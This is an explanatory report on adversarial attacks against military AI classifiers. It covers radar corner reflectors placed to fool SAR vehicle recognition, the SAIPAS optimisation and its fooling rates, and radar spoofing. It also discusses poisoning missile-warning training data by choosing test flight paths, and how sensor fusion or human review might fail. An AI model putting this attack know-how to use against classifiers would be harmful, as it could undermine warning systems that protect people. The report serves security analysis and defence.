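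A corner reflector is a cheap alternative made of three metal plates joined at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. Microwaves bounce between the plates and return towards the radar, which records a bright spot. A reflector one foot wide can return as much energy as a far larger object and hide nearby objects. Each reflector works over about a quarter of a circle, so four can cover every compass direction.

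In early attacks on SAR target recognition, researchers edited the pixels of stored radar images, as others had done with photographs. Some then used models of how objects scatter radar waves to make their edits look more like real echoes, but even these could be impossible to build. One method could put a bright spot in a radar shadow, where a real reflector would return nothing because the beam doesn't reach it. Researchers still work on stored images. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) slightly bends parts of a radar image to exploit classifiers that rely on the background as well as the vehicle.

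The RAND team tested reflectors in a simple simulation. They trained a model to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in radar scenes. Its mean average precision, which measures performance on both tasks, was 57 per cent. Adding the computed echo of a one-foot reflector to the centre of each vehicle reduced the score to 32 per cent, while reflectors scattered at random had no measurable effect. After the team retrained the model on vehicles with reflectors, it scored 56 per cent on them. The team concluded that the tactic was a poor choice, because the defender could adapt and the bright spots might prompt a closer look.

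### Reflectors for an unknown viewing angle

A reflector's echo changes with the radar's viewing angle, which a vehicle's owner may not know in advance. Earlier simulations assumed that the attacker knew this angle. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), which the US Air Force partly funded, removed that assumption.

They used MSTAR, a collection of real radar images that two American military research agencies made in the 1990s. It shows ten types of vehicle and other military equipment from all around. For each type, the team searched for positions and orientations of four reflectors, each 30 centimetres across. They calculated the reflectors' echoes from many directions, passed them through a simulated version of the radar's processing and added the result to the real image. Writing Θ for the arrangement of reflectors and N for the number of views, they looked for the Θ that maximised

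(1/N) · Σ loss(real imageₙ + reflector echoesₙ(Θ), correct label)

The target was AConvNet, a SAR classifier that correctly identified 99.6 per cent of ordinary images. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, AConvNet misclassified an average of 69.1 per cent of the images it had previously got right. Four reflectors at random positions, still facing four different ways, fooled it only 7.4 per cent of the time. Most of the effect therefore came from the placement of the bright spots rather than their presence.

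The result varied with what the attacker had and knew:

| Simulated attack on AConvNet | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Three reflectors, viewing angle unknown | 40.7% |
| Four reflectors, viewing angle unknown | 69.1% |
| Eight reflectors, viewing angle unknown | 82.2% |
| One reflector, viewing angle known to within 45° | 47.3% |
| One reflector, viewing angle known exactly | up to 99.2% |

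In the last case the team tested each arrangement on the same image they had used to design it, so 99.2 per cent is a best case. Arrangements designed against AConvNet also worked well against some other networks, including AlexNet, which they fooled 76.9 per cent of the time. Those designed against the other networks generally transferred less well. All five networks were trained on MSTAR, which probably made transfer easier.

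Lemeire's team counted any wrong label as a success, so a T-62 tank reported as a T-72 tank would count towards the 69.1 per cent fooling rate. That error could matter to an analyst counting particular weapons, but it would not hide the tank from a commander checking whether any were present. The classifier also received images with a vehicle already near the centre, so it did not have to find one in a landscape.

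The simulation ignores waves that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle, and cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. It also assumes that the attacker can place every reflector exactly and knows the radar's technical specifications. Reflectors at the calculated positions might obstruct a hatch or a gunsight, and those on the ground would be in the wrong place once the vehicle moved.

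RAND retrained its model on single reflectors at the centre of vehicles, whereas the newer attack searches for the most damaging positions. The earlier record of adaptive attacks suggests that an attacker could search again after the defender retrains. Lemeire's team did not test a retrained classifier, so neither study measured whether retraining would protect a classifier against repeated searches.

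The two teams also differed on how human reviewers would respond. RAND's researchers thought that bright spots would attract attention, since they often indicate man-made objects. Lemeire and colleagues argued that people find radar images hard to read and therefore depend on software, so an attacker has less need to be subtle. Both may be right, because an analyst could notice something odd about a vehicle without being able to tell its type.

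No published flight test resolves these questions, though armed forces may have run secret tests. *SAIPAS*, in a version revised in or after October 2026, states that "no attacks against SAR systems have been physically demonstrated", meaning adversarial attacks on recognition software. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, proposed weakening part of the radar image instead of adding bright spots. They based their claim that the method has strong potential for physical use on its resemblance to electronic jamming, not on a physical test.

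### Fooling the radar itself

An attacker with a transmitter may have no reason to target the classifier. Some jammers record a radar's pulses and send back altered copies, which can put noise or false objects anywhere in the image. The RAND team pointed out that such signals could fool people as well as AI, and saw no reason for an attacker to use a signal that fooled only the AI. In this report's terms, the attacker would choose spoofing over an adversarial example.

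The argument is strongest when the attacker is a state with good electronic warfare equipment. An attacker must track the radar accurately to transmit false echoes, and the transmissions could give it away. Reflectors are cheap and emit nothing, so a weaker force might still prefer them, particularly if it expected nobody to examine most of the images.

RAND's sceptical conclusion covers only attempts to hide objects. Its researchers recognised that decoys could cause enough false alarms to overwhelm human reviewers, but left that problem for later work. They also left out attacks on data inside American computer networks. Wang and colleagues found that hiding was the harder task with road signs, and the same may be true here, so RAND's results are weak evidence that causing false alarms would be equally impractical.

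The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's long-term research agency, has a programme meant to test attacks under more realistic conditions. The programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled military systems as an enemy might, combining adversarial examples with cyber attacks and electronic warfare. It focuses on autonomous ground and air vehicles, so its tests might not involve the sensors used for missile warning.

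## Whether the findings carry over to missile warning

None of the experiments described so far attacked a missile-warning classifier. They suggest that an attacker could cause a false warning only if four assumptions hold: that a learned classifier affects the warning, that the attacker can present a chosen signal to the sensor or tamper with the training data, that the attacker can approximate a secret model without sending it test inputs, and that neither comparison with other sensors nor human review would catch the error.

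Hiding a real launch rests on similar assumptions. A state planning a surprise attack would have to hide nearly all of its missiles. If each had a 90 per cent chance of going unnoticed (an invented figure) and the chances were independent, ten missiles would all go unnoticed only about 35 per cent of the time. Using the same trick on every missile could improve those odds, but a failure could then expose all of them.

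The motive for a false warning is less obvious, because a state that made the United States believe it was under attack might be struck in return. The attacker might want a third country to be blamed or have a smaller aim, such as teaching operators to ignore alarms.

### Whether a learned classifier affects the warning

In *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Chernavskikh (2024) writes that missile-warning systems use rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. Rule-based AI follows rules that people wrote. Some experts he cites expect nuclear-armed states to keep using it because a failure would have such severe consequences. An opponent who worked out the rules could still deceive such a program, but research on adversarial examples provides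 little evidence of how easily.

If False Track Reduction is in service, it gives an attacker a learned classifier to target, mainly to hide a launch. Causing false alarms could become a more realistic aim with software that issues its own alerts, as the proposed Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine would.

### Producing the signal

A state that wants to hide a launch can alter the missile, but the plume will still be hot and the missile must still reach its target. False Track Reduction also uses dozens of features of a track, whereas an image classifier may use thousands of pixels, so there are fewer inputs across which tiny changes can add up. Larger changes to the flight path could reduce the missile's range or accuracy.

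To cause a false alarm, an attacker needs something that moves and heats up like a missile when satellites watch it from different angles. Launching a rocket may be the simplest way, but that is spoofing and would work without any machine learning.

In the RAND paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) accepted that manipulating inputs may be harder in nuclear matters than in image recognition. An attacker might have to move forces in a particular pattern or release statements in a particular order, though Geist and Lohn thought this possible in principle. They also pointed out that a hacker could alter data at a system's inputs, its outputs or on the way to the display. A hacker with access to the display could show operators a false attack without fooling any classifier.

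### Shaping the training data

The real launches in Northrop Grumman's training archive probably include other countries' missile tests. If so, a rival can shape some of the training examples by choosing how to fly its tests. This is an inference from how the filter learns. Geist and Lohn's list of ways to tamper with training data included an adversary choosing its behaviour to "set false precedent", but they did not apply the idea to missile tests.

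The rival's share of the data could be large. The Space Force's figures imply about 65 real events a year. If ten of those were one rival's tests (another invented figure), that rival would supply about 15 per cent of the year's real examples. Biggio's team did serious damage with one poisoned image in 100. But they also chose its label, whereas American analysts would presumably recognise a missile test and label it correctly.

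The rival could still fly all its tests on one path and save a different path for war. A classifier that had not been trained on the wartime path might give it a lower score. But a state that never tested the wartime path would be less sure that its missiles could follow it. The archive also covers many years and several countries, which would dilute the effect of the rival's tests.

The effects of the poisoning would also have to last. Traditional sabotage usually has immediate and visible effects, as the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* observes in explaining why data poisoning is hard to fit into the law of war. An adversary that flew missile tests to mislead a classifier might not benefit until a war many years later, and by then the Americans could have retrained or replaced the classifier.

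In *The Data Is the Target* (November 2026), Bresnick and Probasco argue that AI analysis of large amounts of data "opens the door to data corruption as a military strategy". They point to the decision-support systems that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are adopting, including the Maven Smart System, which American forces use for targeting and other tasks. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* treats poisoning as a weapon that the United States and its adversaries might use against each other. One of its examples is a surveillance classifier that misreads a battlefield after training on contaminated terrain data. Systems that draw on many outside sources probably give an attacker more opportunities to insert corrupted data than an archive of satellite tracks does.

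### Copying a model that nobody outside can query

Geist and Lohn wrote that an attacker can manipulate inputs without access to the trained system, so even a well-protected AI could be vulnerable. They cited work by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, but the attackers in that work trained a substitute model on the target's outputs for inputs they had chosen. A foreign state can't send inputs to an American missile-warning classifier and read the results. A missile test is a poor replacement for a query, because any public American statement about the test reflects the judgement of the whole warning chain.

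An attacker who cannot query the classifier would have to develop the attack on a model trained on different data and rely on it transferring, which was unreliable even with handwritten digits. Russia and China are better placed than most attackers, since their own warning satellites could record some of the same launches. But their sensors and software may differ from the American ones in ways that prevent the attack from transferring.

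This uncertainty matters more for hiding a launch than for causing false alarms. Someone causing false alarms could try again after a failure, at least until the other side noticed, while a state hiding a first strike would get only one attempt and could face nuclear retaliation if it failed.

Geist and Lohn worried that a state might take the risk anyway and attack because its leaders were convinced they had found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the AI would judge safe. Their confidence would be dangerous even if the trick didn't work. Keeping the model secret also offers little reassurance, because spies might steal it. Geist and Lohn recommended designing such systems to stay secure even if an enemy obtained the algorithm.

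### Whether a second sensor would catch the error

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker can make an infrared classifier report a missile that isn't there 10 per cent of the time, and can do the same to a radar classifier. If the errors are independent, both classifiers are wrong together 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. If one cause fools both, they could be wrong together up to 10 per cent of the time. For cases in between, the probability is

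p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

where p is each classifier's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7 per cent.

A rule that protects against false alarms can make it easier to hide a launch. If two sensors must both report a missile before anyone raises a warning, an attacker can hide a launch by fooling either one. With an independent 10 per cent chance of fooling each, the attacker succeeds 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent of the time.

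| Invented example: each sensor fooled 10% of the time | Errors independent | One cause always fools both |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm, if both sensors must report a missile | 1% | 10% |
| False alarm, if one report is enough | 19% | 10% |
| Missed launch, if both sensors must report a missile | 19% | 10% |
| Missed launch, if one report is enough | 1% | 10% |

American operators check satellite data against radar data, but they weigh the evidence themselves and need not follow a fixed rule. Radars detect a missile later in its flight than satellites do. Fooling the satellites' classifier might therefore reduce the United States' warning time without hiding the attack altogether.

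An adversarial example made for an infrared classifier would probably have no effect on a radar classifier, which receives different data and has learned different rules. A decoy rocket would be hot and solid, so it could show up on both sensors. Dual sensors therefore protect better against adversarial examples than against spoofing.

Having separate sensors gives less protection if one model fuses all the feeds. For example, a model might multiply the infrared evidence by 0.7 and the radar evidence by 0.3, add the results and report a missile if the total exceeds 0.6. An attacker who raises the infrared evidence to 0.95 gets a total of 0.695 even if the radar evidence is only 0.1. Two separate classifiers with the same threshold would have disagreed, and an operator would have seen that. A backdoor in the fused model could also affect how it handles every feed at once.

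These numbers are invented too, and a better model could learn to require agreement between sensors. Designers could also keep a separate classifier for each sensor and show operators each one's result alongside the fused result.

### Human review and past false alarms

Studies disagree about whether people would trust a warning classifier too much or too little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) describes a tabletop exercise on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in which players trusted human advice more than machine advice. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Chernavskikh and Palayer were more concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without scrutiny. Even people who fully understand a system may be unable to check its output when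 time is short or the data are complex. In 2003 the American Patriot missile-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft despite having human operators in the loop, as Messmer (2025) notes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for Chatham House, a British policy institute.

Distrust of the classifier would help an operator reject a false alarm, but could also lead the operator to reject a true one. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in its study that poisoned data could lead to paralysis as well as accidental escalation.

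Two Cold War false alarms are among the best-known tests of human review. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack because data simulating one had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip put false missile counts into messages from NORAD to other command posts. The counts changed erratically, and the sensors again showed no attack.

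In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would attack with so few, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested. He judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. According to Messmer, the system had mistaken unusual sunbeams passing through clouds for missiles.

The faults in 1979 and 1980 arose downstream of the sensors, so checking the original sensor data exposed them. The same check could catch an intruder who altered only the displays. It would be less useful against a false signal in the sensor data, like the one sunlight caused in 1983. Petrov relied then on his sense that a real attack would involve far more than the five missiles reported. An attacker who studied his reasoning could simulate a larger attack.

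All three alarms were accidents, and none involved a modern learned classifier. A deliberate attacker, unlike a faulty chip, would try to make the errors look convincing. People caught these faults, but that gives no basis for estimating how often they would catch a deception designed to get past them.

### What the analysts base their worries on

Geist and Lohn relied most directly on adversarial machine learning research, including the poisoning experiments by Biggio's team. Their paper grew out of three 2017 workshops where specialists in AI and nuclear security discussed how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. Some participants thought the relevant tasks were too hard for AI, while others thought AI should have no part in nuclear decisions. A group that Geist and Lohn called "Subversionists" focused on how an adversary might trick AI.

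Not all the Subversionists concluded that fooling AI made war more likely. Many nuclear missiles sit on mobile launchers, and a state might fear that an enemy could use AI to find and destroy them. If the state was confident of fooling that AI, it would have less reason to fire first, but if it was equally confident of hiding its own first strike, it would be less deterred from launching one. Geist and Lohn wrote before RAND's test with patches on a Jeep, so they had little evidence on how well adversarial attacks work outside a computer.

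Researchers writing for SIPRI have mostly worried about general unreliability. Contributors to its 2019 volume on AI, strategic stability and nuclear risk described machine learning as brittle, meaning it can fail badly when a task differs slightly from its training, and as too opaque for commanders to predict. Avin and Amadae (2019) treated autonomy and machine learning as risk factors in nuclear systems in their chapter of that volume, *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons, computers and people*.

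In a 2024 paper, Chernavskikh wrote that advanced models make confident mistakes even without an attacker, and that adversaries can also deceive them by poisoning training data or manipulating inputs. He added, citing research on cyber defence, that strengthening a model against attack often makes it worse at detecting new threats. If the same is true of missile warning, a classifier hardened against deception might be more likely to miss an unfamiliar missile.

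Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, also written for SIPRI, mentioned corrupted training data but gave more attention to opacity, immature systems and the small number of nuclear crises a model could learn from. They saw danger in both false alarms and missed launches, and thought that fear of missing an attack could push states to automate faster. Chernavskikh and Palayer listed adversarial attacks among the weaknesses of military AI, but mainly argued that AI could speed up decisions and weaken human judgement even when used outside nuclear systems.

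Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* (September 2026) that a promise of human control is not enough. AI might shape how leaders detect threats and interpret warnings long before they make a decision, or leave them so little time that they have to rely on it. She called for fail-safe reviews, independent and periodic checks on whether nuclear systems are protected against accidental or unauthorised use. She bases her argument on the complexity of these systems and governments' poor understanding of AI's role in them, not on adversarial examples. Her argument applies to the agreement between Presidents Xi and Biden to keep AI out of launch decisions, since a classifier could mislead a president without making any decision itself.

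### The case for AI in early warning

AI could also make a mistaken launch less likely. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes several ways it might help. Software could rule out false tracks, compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, and combine data from more sources than analysts can examine during a crisis. It could also spot odd sensor readings that point to a fault. Technical failures have caused several past nuclear false alarms.

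It is harder to say whether AI would have prevented the 1983 alarm. A classifier trained on many examples of sunlight on clouds might have recognised the pattern, but the Soviet system was new and the conditions were unusual. Comparing signatures has a similar weakness, because a real missile of an unfamiliar type might look less credible than it should. Agahi also cautioned that AI may correctly detect a launch without understanding the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

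Messmer argued that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis, because it recognises patterns faster than people do. She had reservations about false alarms, scarce crisis data and decisions nobody can explain, but she did not discuss deliberate attacks on the model. Geist and Lohn also thought that more reliable warning could reduce the risk of retaliating against an attack that wasn't happening, although they feared that a state confident in its ability to predict escalation might take more risks.

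Messmer and Williams disagree about time partly because they imagine different uses of it. Faster software doesn't lengthen a missile's flight, but if AI confirms or dismisses a warning a minute sooner, leaders gain a minute to think, provided their procedures let them use it that way. If both sides use the faster warning to respond faster, neither gains time to think.

A good filter would be useful every day, because operators deal with thousands of false tracks every month. An adversary might never try to deceive it, but if one did, it would probably be during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.
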